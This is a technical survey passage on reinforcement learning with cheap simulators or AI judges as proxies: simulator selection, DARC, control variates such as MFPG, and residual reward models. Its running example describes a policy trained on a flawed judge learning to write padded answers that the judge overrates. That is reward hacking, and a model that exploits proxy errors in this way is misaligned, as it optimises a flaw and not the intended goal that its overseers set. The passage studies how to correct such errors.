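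They tested this on a flying robot with two simulators, a grid and the more realistic Gazebo. The learner needed fewer Gazebo samples than the original algorithm. When they made the grid noisier, it took more samples in Gazebo, both in total and as a share of all its samples. They also tested a variant on a wheeled robot in a corridor. It learned faster per real sample than a robot with no simulator or one that started from a policy trained on 100 simulated samples, though this result rests on two runs. One weakness of the rule is that low variance shows only that the learner has seen enough data to predict confidently, and a simulator can be easy to predict but wrong about the real robot.

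Ryou, Wang and Karaman (2024) encountered the pessimism problem in *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Re-planning*, where they wanted a drone to fly through a series of waypoints as fast as possible. The check that needed the least computation was an idealised calculation of the motor speeds that a flight would require. At high speed, this calculation produced extreme motor commands that the drone's controller would have smoothed out, so in one of their examples the drone could fly faster in a detailed simulation than the idealised model allowed. They add that the error can go the other way.

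Their method doesn't treat the cheap check as a limit. It trains a model to predict the probability $P$ that a planned flight is feasible at each level, using the correlation between levels to make up for the small number of real flights. The planner's reward is the expected time saved, given that probability. During training, the method picks out the flights with the highest uncertainty,

$$u = 1 - \max(P,\, 1-P)$$

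and tests many of them at the cheap level but only a few in the air. A flight with a 55% chance of being feasible has an uncertainty of 0.45 and is a better use of a test than one with a 97% chance, whose uncertainty is 0.03. A flight that the idealised model wrongly rejects can still get a test, provided the prediction for it is uncertain enough. The resulting planner cut flight times by 4.7% on average and by up to 25%. That comparison is with a standard planning method, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing levels.

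A simpler rule is to switch simulators based on the reward instead of uncertainty. *Adaptive Learning of Design Strategies over Non-Hierarchical Multi-Fidelity Models via Policy Alignment* (2024) describes its use in airfoil design, where the learner moved to a more accurate simulator once its reward had converged.

None of these rules weighs what a sample teaches against what it costs. Sifaou and Simeone (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization*, do so for a learner that has a fixed log of real data and a budget for simulation, but no further access to the real system. They train several policies, each on a different random half of the log, and treat the identity of the best one, $U$, as unknown. In each round they choose the simulator $k$ with the highest ratio

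$$\frac{I(U; B_k)}{\lambda_k}$$

where $I(U;B_k)$ is the expected reduction in uncertainty about $U$ from a batch of data $B_k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the simulator's cost. If even the highest ratio falls below $1/\sqrt{\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the remaining budget, they use the most accurate simulator.

For example, suppose three simulators offer gains of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5 and use 1, 5 and 20 units of the budget. Their ratios of gain to budget used are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.025. With 900 units left, the threshold is 0.033 and the rule selects the middle simulator. With 400 left, the threshold is 0.05, which is above all three ratios, so the rule selects the most accurate simulator. The threshold rises as the budget runs down, which makes the learner more likely to use accurate data near the end.

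Sifaou and Simeone tested the rule on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They made three less accurate versions of the simulator by multiplying gravity by 2.75, 2 and 1.25. The rule earned the highest return at every budget they tried. Always using one version did clearly worse. An even split across versions was competitive at large budgets but fell well behind at small ones.

They also prove that the total shortfall in return grows no faster than $\sqrt{\Gamma}\log\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is now the whole budget, so the shortfall per unit of budget shrinks towards zero as the budget grows. However, the proof assumes that the top simulator is identical to the real system and that extra data from lower-fidelity simulators never make the policy worse. Much of what a user would want to know is whether the second assumption holds. A misleading simulator could also score well on information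 gain, because it can make the learner confident about the wrong policy.

### Training on simulated data directly

All of these methods decide where to collect the next sample. Another approach is to collect plenty of simulated data and a little real data and train on both at once. The simplest way is pooling, which puts everything in one training set. If a share $w$ of the data is simulated, the policy in effect maximises

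$$(1-w)\,J_{\text{real}} + w\,J_{\text{sim}}$$

Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, describe pooling as simple and effective, and cite work that uses it both in reinforcement learning and in training robots to imitate demonstrations. But too much weight on the simulated data gives the wrong answer, as with any biased proxy added to the true reward. In the cornering example, if every speed has the same mix of data, the optimistic simulator makes fast look better than medium when there are more than five simulated laps for each real one, and the pessimistic simulator makes slow look better than medium when there are more than two. Simulated data are usually far more plentiful than that, so the weights matter a great deal.

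DARC (Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers), which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts the simulated rewards instead. It is meant for cases where the reward formula is right but the dynamics are wrong. Each simulated step from $s$ to $s'$ gets the reward

$$r_{\text{adj}} = r + \log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a)}{p_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)}$$

so the policy loses reward for relying on outcomes that are more common in simulation than in reality.

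Neither probability is available directly, but two classifiers can estimate their ratio. Both learn to tell real data from simulated data. One sees the whole step and outputs $c(s,a,s')$, the probability that the step is real, while the other sees only the situation and action and outputs $c(s,a)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a)}{p_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)} = \frac{c(s,a,s')}{1-c(s,a,s')} \cdot \frac{1-c(s,a)}{c(s,a)}$$

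The factor with $c(s,a)$ is needed because the real data may be scarcer or contain different actions, and either would make a step look simulated even if the dynamics were identical.

In the cornering example, a fast lap succeeds 90% of the time in the optimistic simulator and 20% of the time on the real car. If the classifiers see equally many real and simulated fast laps, $c(s,a)$ is 0.5 and a successful lap is real with probability 0.2/1.1, or 0.18. The adjustment is then log(0.2/0.9) = −1.50 for a success and log(0.8/0.1) = +2.08 for a failure, and its average over simulated laps is −1.15. The average adjustment is never positive, because it always equals minus the KL divergence of the real outcomes from the simulated ones, which measures how much the two distributions differ.

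| Cornering speed | Real success rate | Adjusted reward, optimistic simulator | Adjusted reward, pessimistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Fast | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.27 |

DARC picks the right speed with the optimistic simulator but picks slow with the pessimistic one. It penalises any mismatch between the simulator and reality, even where reality is better, so it makes medium look even worse than the raw pessimistic simulator did (0.21 instead of 0.4). DARC therefore needs to assume that a policy that is optimal on the real system is also nearly optimal in the simulator. Like the optimism condition, this assumption excludes simulators that make the best behaviour look bad.

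The same ratio can also be used as a weight. H2O, the training method that Sifaou and Simeone build on, multiplies the learning error on each simulated step by the ratio instead of adding its logarithm to the reward. In the pessimistic simulator, a successful medium lap gets a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so the weighted success rate is 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7, the correct value. Weighting can therefore correct the estimated value of an underrated action, at least when the classifiers are accurate. It can also make the estimate noisy. In the optimistic simulator, failed fast laps are rare but get a weight of 8, so a few of them can dominate the estimate. H2O also lowers its value estimates where the two dynamics differ most, which again puts an underrated action at a disadvantage.

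PAR (Policy Adaptation by Representation mismatch), from Lyu and colleagues in 2024, measures the mismatch between simulator and reality without classifiers. It learns a compressed description of situations, predicts the next description under the real dynamics, and compares this prediction with what happened in the simulator. The larger the difference, the more it subtracts from the simulated reward. As with DARC, a mismatch lowers an action's reward even when the real outcome would be better than the simulated one.

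Liu and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on control variates that the guarantees for DARC and similar methods can weaken as the dynamics gap grows. Neither DARC nor PAR is designed to handle a wrong reward formula. If a simulator has perfect dynamics but rewards the car for average speed instead of lap time, DARC's two probabilities are equal, so its adjustment is zero and the policy trains on the wrong reward. The 2026 experiments by Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that imperfect dynamics also remain a problem in practice, since most competing methods that used cheap data did well only on tasks where a policy trained purely in the cheap simulator already transferred.

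## Using cheap data only to reduce noise in the policy update

Pooling, DARC and PAR all put simulated rewards into the objective. A control variate leaves the objective unchanged and uses the simulated data only to estimate whether the few labelled attempts were better or worse than usual.

Suppose an expert and an AI judge both score the same ten answers from a policy, and the judge's average for these ten is well above its average for thousands of other answers from the same policy. If the judge and the expert tend to agree, the ten answers are probably an unusually good sample, so the expert's average is too high an estimate for the whole policy. We can correct it by subtracting part of the difference between the judge's two averages.

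### Deriving the estimator

Let $\bar t$ be the average true grade of $n$ answers, $\bar p$ the average proxy score of the same answers, and $\bar q$ the average proxy score of $N$ separate answers. The estimate of the policy's mean true reward is

$$\hat\mu = \bar t + c\,(\bar p - \bar q)$$

where $c$ is a number to choose. If all the answers come from the same policy and the same mix of questions, $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ have the same expected value $\mu_p$, so for any fixed $c$

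$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] = \mu_t + c\,(\mu_p - \mu_p) = \mu_t$$

The proxy's bias cancels, however large it is, but the proof requires the $n$ graded answers to be a random sample. If the expert grades only answers that the judge scored highly, both $\bar t$ and $\bar p$ are biased.

The choice of $c$ affects only the noise. When $N$ is so large that $\bar q$ is practically exact, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_t^2 + 2c\,\text{Cov}(t,p) + c^2\sigma_p^2\right)$$

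where $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_p^2$ are the variances of single true grades and proxy scores. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the best coefficient, and substituting it back gives the smallest variance:

$$c^* = -\frac{\text{Cov}(t,p)}{\sigma_p^2} = -\rho\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_p}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\mu) = (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between true grades and proxy scores. Because it is squared, a proxy that ranks everything backwards is as useful as one that ranks everything correctly. With $N$ separate proxy scores and $n$ true labels, $\rho^2$ shrinks to $\rho^2 N/(N+n)$, so a hundred separate scores for each true label give 99% of the possible benefit.

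### The judge and the expert again

In the running example, the expert's grades have a variance of 0.0080, the judge's scores have a variance of 0.0103, and their covariance is 0.0023. The estimator with $c = -1$ takes the judge's mean score over a large sample, 0.682, and adds the average error measured on the paired labels. It is unbiased, but its variance per label is 0.0080 + 0.0103 − 2 × 0.0023 = 0.0137, so it needs 171 expert grades to match the precision of 100 grades without the judge. The variance is this high because each of the rare padded answers shifts the measured error by about 0.7. With these variances, $c = -1$ only helps when the correlation is above 0.57, and here it is 0.25.

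The best coefficient is −0.22, which lowers the variance to 0.0075. That is a saving of about 6%, so 94 expert grades do the work of 100. A better judge would save far more:

| Correlation with the expert | Variance left | Expert grades that do the work of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 94 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 19 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 2 |

(The same correction, applied to preference labels, can remove an AI annotator's average bias.)

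The proof of unbiasedness assumes a fixed $c$, but in practice $c$ has to be estimated from data. If a batch of expert grades contains no padded answer, every expert grade equals 0.4 plus half the judge's score, so the fitted $c$ is −0.5 and the estimate is 0.741 for every such batch. The estimate appears to have no noise, but the true mean is 0.728. The harm is small in this case. Keeping $c = -0.5$ for later batches would give a variance of 0.0083, about 3% higher than without the judge.

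A policy update needs the gradient rather than the mean reward. The estimator also works on gradient terms, each a grade times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, but the variance reduction then depends on the correlation between those terms. For detailed answers, this correlation is 0.99, because both terms contain the same $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and the control variate removes nearly 99% of the variance. Subtracting the mean grade removes slightly more and needs no judge. After the mean is subtracted from both sets of grades, the correlation between gradient terms is −0.15 and the judge removes only 2% of the remaining variance. A fair test of a control variate therefore compares it with training that already subtracts a baseline.

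### Matching simulated runs to real ones

A judge can score the very answer that the expert graded. A simulator has to produce a run of its own, and two independent runs of the same policy have uncorrelated returns, which makes the control variate useless. Liu and colleagues solve this by making the simulated run as close a copy of the real one as the simulator allows. Their method, multi-fidelity policy gradients (MFPG), repeats these steps for every update:

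1. Draw a random number $\varepsilon_t$ for each time step and run the policy in the target environment. The policy outputs a mean $m_\theta(s_t)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_\theta(s_t)$, and the action is $a_t = m_\theta(s_t) + \sigma_\theta(s_t)\,\varepsilon_t$.
2. Reset the simulator to the same initial state and run the policy there with the same random numbers.
3. Run the policy many more times in the simulator with fresh random numbers.
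4. Compute a number $X$ for every run, whose gradient is that run's contribution to the policy gradient.
5. Estimate $c$ from the matched pairs, smoothing the correlation and the standard deviations over earlier updates because one batch contains so few pairs.
6. Update the policy with the combined gradient.

The actions can still differ when the random numbers are shared. If the real robot slips and the simulated one doesn't, they reach different states, and the policy responds to each state separately. Chance events in the environments also stay independent, because nobody can replay a real gust of wind in the simulator.

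The experiments use REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm from 1992 that computes the return of each run from its actual rewards:

$$X = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. $V(s_t)$ is a learned prediction of it, and subtracting this prediction plays the same role as subtracting the mean grade. With $n$ matched pairs, the update direction is

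$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\left[X_i^{\text{real}} + c\,\big(X_i^{\text{sim}} - \bar X^{\text{sim}}\big)\right]$$

where $\bar X^{\text{sim}}$ is the average over the separate simulated runs. Liu and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions and with a non-zero correlation, training converges to a policy that no small change can improve in the target environment, whatever the simulator's dynamics. In their bound on the speed of convergence, the noise term shrinks by the factor $1-\rho^2$. This part of the result is less secure, because $\rho$ and $c$ describe the single number $X$ while the noise that slows training is in its gradient, and the two need not shrink by the same factor.

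Khairy and Balaprakash introduced the use of a simulator as a control variate in reinforcement learning. They kept a table of the value of each action in each state, estimated from pairs of real and simulated returns. To get a matched pair, they replayed the real run's sequence of actions in the simulator, using a known mapping from real states to simulated ones. This works only if the simulator can pass through the mapped states, which is a strong condition when the dynamics differ. Sharing random numbers instead of actions avoids this condition and also extends the approach to continuous actions, which cannot be listed in a table.

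### Tests on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested the REINFORCE version on three standard simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The cheap simulator used the normal physics, and the target environment multiplied gravity or friction by 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 2 or 5. Each update used 100 steps of target data and up to 100 times as many steps from the cheap simulator. The main comparison covered 15 settings with 20 training runs each.

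On Hopper and Walker2d, with changes of up to a factor of two, MFPG was the only method that significantly beat training on target data alone in all eight settings. However, DARC and PAR sometimes gained more where simulated data transferred well. On HalfCheetah, the simulator was misleading. Over the same range of changes, DARC and training purely in simulation did significantly worse than training on target data alone, while MFPG did about the same. PAR did best there, but Liu and colleagues had to tune its penalty separately for each robot, whereas MFPG used one configuration throughout.

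The next table counts how often each method failed badly, meaning its median final return was less than half that of training on target data alone. The additional settings had only five runs each.

| Method | Main settings (15) | Additional settings (24) |
|---|---|---|
| MFPG | 1 | 1 |
| PAR | 1 | 3 |
| DARC | 5 | 7 |
| Simulator only | 5 | 8 |

MFPG helped more when the correlation $\rho$ was higher. On Hopper, $\rho$ was high when gravity was multiplied by 0.8, moderate at 2 and close to zero at 5. The advantage over target-only training shrank in the same order and disappeared at 5. Sharing the random numbers mattered most when the two environments were similar, because runs then differed mainly due to the policy's own randomness. MFPG also helped much less when target data were plentiful. At 1.2 times normal friction, it gave clear gains with 100 or 200 target steps per update but made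 little difference above 500.

In the same friction setting, Liu and colleagues measured the variance of $X$ directly. At most stages of training, MFPG reduced it far more than subtracting the learned prediction $V$ did. So the result from the judge example, where the baseline produced nearly all of the variance reduction, does not hold for every task.

In the test with the simulator's reward reversed, training in the simulator alone taught Hopper to end each episode as quickly as possible. With 100 target steps per update, target-only training made limited progress, and MFPG did substantially better than both. The correlation was negative, which made $c$ positive and gave the correction the right sign. All the methods in this test used plain REINFORCE without subtracting $V$, so some of MFPG's gain may come from removing noise that an ordinary baseline would also have removed.

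### The PPO version

Most current work on simulated robots uses PPO (proximal policy optimization) instead of REINFORCE. PPO learns from short pieces of a run and uses a learned value function, called a critic, to predict the rewards after each piece ends. It takes several small steps from each batch of data and limits how far they move the policy. Simply replacing REINFORCE with PPO in the method above works badly. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that versions without safeguards made the estimate noisier than using target data alone in most training iterations, sometimes by a factor of more than 1,000. Their redesigned method, MFPG-PPO, makes four main changes.

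Over a long run, the real robot and its simulated copy drift apart and their correlation weakens. MFPG-PPO resets the copy to the robot's recorded state every 24 steps in the locomotion tests and every 20 steps on a physical robot. If only one of them falls, the method excludes the other's steps from the paired data until the next reset.

**A fallback to $c = 0$.** The algorithm uses the simulated data only if the measured correlation differs from zero at a 90% confidence level and the correction lowers the variance in the current data. Otherwise it sets $c$ to zero and does an ordinary PPO update on target data. It also re-estimates $c$ as the policy changes within a batch. In one test, removing either the checks or the re-estimation did no more than lower performance, but removing both made learning collapse. The checks cannot detect errors that are absent from the batch, so in the running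 example, a batch without padded answers would pass both checks.

**A budget for each source.** When simulation also takes up part of the budget, the best ratio of simulated to target samples depends on the correlation and on the budget that one sample of each uses, $w_{\text{real}}$ and $w_{\text{sim}}$:

$$\nu^* = \max\left\{1,\; \sqrt{\frac{w_{\text{real}}}{w_{\text{sim}}}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right\}$$

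The simulated total includes the matched samples, so at a ratio of 1 there are no separate simulated samples and no correction. Suppose a true label uses 10 units of a 1,000-unit budget and a cheap score uses 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 6.5, or about 60 true labels and 395 cheap scores. The variance is then 48% lower than with 100 true labels alone. With the running example's correlation of 0.25, the ratio is 1 and the judge isn't worth using. Even if a true label used 100 times as much of the budget as a judge score, the judge would lower the variance by only about 1.5%.

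**Some bias in exchange for correlation.** After a reset, a simulated copy starts from a state that the target robot reached, whereas the separate simulated runs continue from states that the simulated robot reached. Their average values of $X$ can therefore differ, and the expected error is

$$c\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X^{\text{sim}}_{\text{matched}}] - \mathbb{E}[X^{\text{sim}}_{\text{separate}}]\big)$$

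More data do not shrink this error. Liu and colleagues could have removed it by also starting the separate runs from the target robot's recorded states, but they show that this would leave another source of noise. If the few recorded states are unusually easy, every simulated run from them is easy as well, so the simulated runs can't be used to detect that the sample was lucky. Liu and colleagues accept the possible bias to reduce that noise. The earlier paper had found that frequent resets sped up learning on Hopper when friction was 1.2 times normal but lowered returns when it was half normal. With the resets, the guarantee that the simulator cannot change what the policy learns no longer strictly holds.

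### Results with PPO

The simulated tests covered four tasks, with a humanoid and a four-legged robot each on flat and rough ground, and four amounts of target data. The target environment was also a simulator, and the low-fidelity simulator had simpler collision shapes and coarser time steps. MFPG-PPO with a fixed ratio of low-fidelity to target data beat PPO trained only on target data in 14 of 16 settings and was never distinguishably worse. The version that sets its own budget beat target-only PPO in all 16, assuming that a target run uses ten times the budget of a low-fidelity run. PAR also improved on target-only PPO in 14 settings but benefited less steadily from extra target data. DARC and pooling made some of the largest gains on the four-legged robot, where policies trained only in the low-fidelity simulator already worked, but they had no reliable gains on the humanoid and sometimes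 did worse than target-only PPO.

MFPG-PPO helped most on the hardest task, the humanoid on rough ground. With 8, 16 or 32 parallel copies of the target environment, it matched or exceeded the average return of PPO with 16 times as much target data. Ordinary PPO collapsed to a return near zero at these three sizes. The factor of 16 counts only target data, because MFPG-PPO also had 4,096 copies of the cheap simulator and both methods started from a policy with some training in that simulator. The factor also comes from the task and data sizes that most favour MFPG-PPO.

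The test on a physical robot is more direct evidence. A Franka robot arm had to lift a cube to a fixed point. Each policy update used only four real episodes. Friction and arm stiffness differed from the simulator, and the camera lost sight of the cube in about 69% of the time steps during training. MFPG-PPO was compared with ordinary PPO, which trained on the real episodes alone. Both started from the same simulation-trained policy, which succeeded in 40% of real attempts. After 80 updates, or 320 real episodes, MFPG-PPO succeeded in 91.7% of attempts and ordinary PPO in 55%. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with 20 test attempts per run. The worst MFPG-PPO run reached 90% and the best ordinary PPO run reached 70%.

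The real arm usually gripped the cube later than the simulated one, so comparing the two step by step gave a correlation of only about 0.17. Comparing episode totals instead raised it to about 0.6. By the formula above, this increases the variance removed from 3% to 36%. The episode totals give only four pairs per update, so Liu and colleagues combined evidence from several updates before deciding whether to trust the correlation. They did not run DARC, PAR or pooling on the arm, so the result shows that the simulated data helped, but not that a control variate was the best way to use them.

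### Where the method stops being useful

Every update needs new true labels. Four robot episodes per update are feasible for a simple task. For a language model, ten expert grades per update would total 5,000 over 500 updates. If experts can provide only a few hundred grades in total, researchers would have to use them differently, for instance to fit a correction that applies to many later answers.

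The simulator must also be able to start from a chosen state. Liu and colleagues left Ant, another standard simulated robot, out of the REINFORCE tests because its observations and reward depend on contact forces that they could not reliably reset. On the arm, they had to measure the cube's position and copy it into the simulator. An AI judge avoids this problem because it scores the same answer that the expert scores.

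A control variate helps little when the correlation is weak, since a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9% of the variance. If padding spreads in the running example until the judge's scores no longer correlate with the expert's, training with a control variate and an up-to-date $c$ loses only the noise reduction. The expert's grades still make padded answers less likely on average.

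## Learning a correction that is added to the proxy

With a learned correction, a few hundred expert grades can influence thousands of policy updates. A model learns $g$ from the labelled attempts and predicts it for every later attempt, so the policy optimises predictions that are sometimes wrong.

### When the difference is easier to learn than the reward

Suppose a judge scores 100 equally common kinds of answer and is right about 98 of them. After 50 labels on randomly chosen answers, about 60 kinds have no label. A reward learned from scratch, with a separate number for each kind, contains no information about those 60. If the learner instead adds a correction to the judge's scores, and sets it to zero for kinds without labels, only about one of the 60 has the wrong reward.

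The saving disappears if the judge's errors on different kinds of answer are unrelated. The learner then has to estimate 100 unknown numbers with or without the judge, so the judge's scores don't help. How wrong the judge is matters less than how simple its errors are. For example, a judge that gives every answer the negative of its true reward is wrong almost everywhere, but the learner can correct each score by subtracting twice that score from it.

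Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method for repairing proxy rewards in a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. The method reached near-optimal performance when it started from a flawed hand-written proxy, but not when the proxy was a neural network with random weights. They suggest learning the reward from scratch when nobody can write down an informative proxy.

### A straight-line correction

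In the running example, the simplest useful correction is a straight line in the judge's score. Suppose the labelled answers include only concise and detailed ones. For these, the expert's grade is always 0.4 plus half the judge's score, so the fitted line is

$$g = 0.4 - 0.5\,r_{\text{proxy}}, \qquad r_{\text{corrected}} = 0.4 + 0.5\,r_{\text{proxy}}$$

This correction fits all its labels exactly, but it still gives padded answers 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85, more than the 0.80 for detailed answers, which are the best kind. A policy trained on the corrected reward for long enough ends up writing padded answers, just as it would with the raw judge.

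One label on a padded answer shows that the judge is wrong by 0.7, but adding that label to the data and refitting the line doesn't solve the problem. The last column shows the corrected rewards after a least-squares fit to 30 concise answers, 19 detailed ones and one padded one.

| Kind of answer | Expert | Judge | Line fitted without padded answers | Line fitted with one padded answer in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
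| Concise | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Detailed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Padded | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

More labels on padded answers would not help either, because no straight line in the judge's score can put detailed answers first. A rising line puts padded answers first, since they have the highest judge score, and a falling line puts concise answers first. The correction needs another input that distinguishes padded answers, such as length or the text itself. If padded answers had their own correction, the single label on a padded answer would be enough to move them to the bottom.

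A more flexible correction can fit this kind of error, but it can also be more wrong about answers that nobody has labelled.

### Residual reward models

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use a neural network as the correction. They call the proxy a prior reward, $r^0$, and keep it fixed throughout training. The corrected reward is

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'_\psi\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

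The network $r'_\psi$ takes the prior's value as an input, along with the situation and the action, so it can easily learn rules such as "subtract twice the prior".

Each label is a preference between two 50-step segments of behaviour. The Bradley–Terry model applies as before, with each segment's total corrected reward in place of a single reward.

Training adjusts only $r'_\psi$. In the derivation, it minimises the usual preference loss plus a penalty on large corrections:

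$$\min_\psi \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r^0 + r'_\psi) + \lVert r'_\psi \rVert^2$$

The penalty comes from assuming that the true reward follows a normal distribution centred on the prior. In practice, Cao and colleagues drop the penalty and pass the network's output through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Tanh limits the size of the correction but, unlike the penalty, does not pull it towards zero when the preferences don't justify a change. The network can therefore output any value in that range on behaviour unlike anything in the labels.

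The limit also makes the scale of the prior important. If the judge in the running example scored answers out of 100, padded answers would lead detailed ones by 10 points, and a correction between −1 and 1 could close that gap by at most 2. Cao and colleagues therefore normalise the prior, but the paper gives two formulas for this. The main text subtracts the running mean and divides by the standard deviation, while the appendix only rescales:

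$$N(x) = \frac{x}{\max(1, \hat\sigma)}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is a running estimate of the prior's standard deviation. According to the appendix, no prior in the experiments had a standard deviation above 1, so this formula left them all unchanged. The choice of formula could matter for other priors. In the running example, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.10, so dividing by it would widen the gap between padded and concise answers from 0.3 to almost 3, and the network could no longer rank concise answers above padded ones.

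Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the policy and store every step, with both its prior reward and its corrected reward.
2. At regular intervals, choose pairs of stored segments and collect preferences between them.
3. Refit $r'_\psi$ to the preferences collected so far.
4. Recalculate the corrected reward of every stored step.
5. Continue training the policy on the stored data.

Step 4, relabelling, is necessary because the policy learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data. Without relabelling, the policy would keep learning from rewards based on outdated corrections. The prior is fixed, so the algorithm can reuse the prior's stored value and recalculate only the network's part.

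### Results on simulated robots

The main tests covered eight tasks, with ten training runs each. Four were robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and two were walking tasks, all with the robot's state as input. The other two repeated arm tasks with camera images instead. Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of prior: a hand-written formula, a reward function written by GPT-5, and a reward learned from demonstrations. They built the method on PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which learns the whole reward from preferences, and used PEBBLE as the baseline. The number of preferences ranged from 500 for a two-legged walker to 10,000 for sweeping a puck into a hole.

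Cao and colleagues report that the residual model did better than PEBBLE with all three priors. The best prior depended on the task. GPT-5's rewards worked best on the arm tasks with state inputs, while the reward learned from demonstrations worked best with images. On the walking tasks, GPT-5's rewards led to slower learning than a formula that only penalised leaning over. GPT-5's reward for the two-legged walker gave half of the maximum for standing still, while the true reward gave one-sixth, so the correction first had to cancel part of the prior.

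The advantage remained when Cao and colleagues cut the number of preferences on the arm tasks from 5,000 to as few as 500. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the residual model stayed at 85% or higher with the hand-written and GPT-5 priors. The prior from demonstrations performed poorly with small batches of preferences because it gave little guidance in situations that the demonstrations did not cover.

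A good prior also offset some errors in the preference labels. In a button-pressing task where each label had a 10% chance of being flipped, the residual model succeeded 98.8% of the time with the hand-written prior, compared with 16.0% for a method that learned the whole reward. With a 15% chance, the success rates were 46.0% and 2.3%.

Neither the prior nor the learned correction was enough by itself. On two arm tasks, policies trained only on a prior succeeded at most 60% of the time, compared with 100% for the full method. When Cao and colleagues set the prior to zero, the method initially did worse than PEBBLE, which has an additional exploration phase before the first preferences. The improvement therefore depends on the information in the prior.

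An alternative to adding a correction is to train a reward network on demonstrations and then fine-tune it on preferences. On the button-pressing task, fine-tuning levelled off at 20% success, while adding a correction to the same demonstration reward reached 100%. Cao and colleagues attribute the failure to the switch from the demonstration loss to the preference loss, after which the gradient fell to almost zero and the network stopped learning. Keeping the demonstration reward fixed as a prior avoids this switch. The comparison covers only one task and one way of fine-tuning, so a different learning rate or schedule might narrow the gap.

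Cao and colleagues also multiplied the hand-written prior by −1, so that it rewarded the arm for moving away from the button. A policy trained only on this prior learned nothing useful, but the residual model still reached 100% success. After about 500 preferences, the corrected reward agreed with the true reward on nearly all comparisons. The error in a reversed prior is large but simple, so a network that takes the prior as an input can learn it quickly. But on a second task, unlocking a door, the residual model with a reversed prior learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which uses no prior.

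Nearly all of these preferences came from a scripted teacher, a program that compares the true rewards of two segments. In the one test with people, five volunteers gave 400 preferences for a window-opening task, and the residual model learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. The volunteers saw each segment's total true reward on the screen, so their labels were not fully independent of it. Cao and colleagues intended the totals as a guide when the choice was close, and found that people often preferred the segment with the lower total.

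### Trials on a physical arm

Cao and colleagues also trained policies in a simulator and ran them on a physical Franka arm without further training. The table shows their success rates there after different amounts of training in simulation.

| Task | Training steps | PEBBLE | Residual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
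| Push a cube | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push a cube | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick up a cube and move it to a goal | 600,000 | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Pick up a cube and move it to a goal | 800,000 | 0.0% | 95.0% |

The prior for reaching was the distance along just one axis. For the other tasks, it was the distance between the hand and the cube, with no information about where the cube should go. This prior still made a large difference in the hardest task, probably because the arm has to reach the cube before any comparison can show what to do with it. With more training, PEBBLE nearly caught up in the two easier tasks.

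The scripted teacher labelled simulated behaviour, so the arm served only to test the finished policies. The teacher gave 50 preferences every 5,000 steps, or 8,000 over 800,000 steps. A program can supply that many easily, but a person taking ten seconds for each would need about 22 hours.

### Choosing what to compare with

The priors in these robot tasks mostly led the policy towards the goal, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied proxies that lead a policy towards bad behaviour. Their method, preference-based reward repair, differs from the residual model both in how it chooses attempts to compare and in how it fits the correction.

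Each round compares $k$ attempts by the newly trained policy with $k$ attempts by the reference policy, which can be trained on a few human demonstrations. The preferences cover all $k^2$ pairs with one attempt from each policy. If the trained policy has learned to exploit an error in the reward, its attempts show the error, and the reference policy's attempts provide a contrast.

A preference between two attempts doesn't determine which reward to change. Suppose the reference policy in the running example writes only concise answers, and the policy trained on the judge writes only padded ones. The expert's preference for the concise answers implies a reward gap of 0.5. The learner can create that gap by raising the reward for concise answers or by lowering it for padded ones.

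| Kind of answer | Expert | Judge | Raise the preferred answer | Lower the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.7 | 0.6 | **1.4** | 0.6 |
| Detailed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Padded | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.1** |

Both corrections fit the preferences equally well. After the first, the next policy copies the reference policy and writes concise answers. After the second, which lowers the reward for padded answers, it writes detailed answers. These are the best kind, and the policy learns to write them even though nobody has labelled one, because the judge already scored them correctly.

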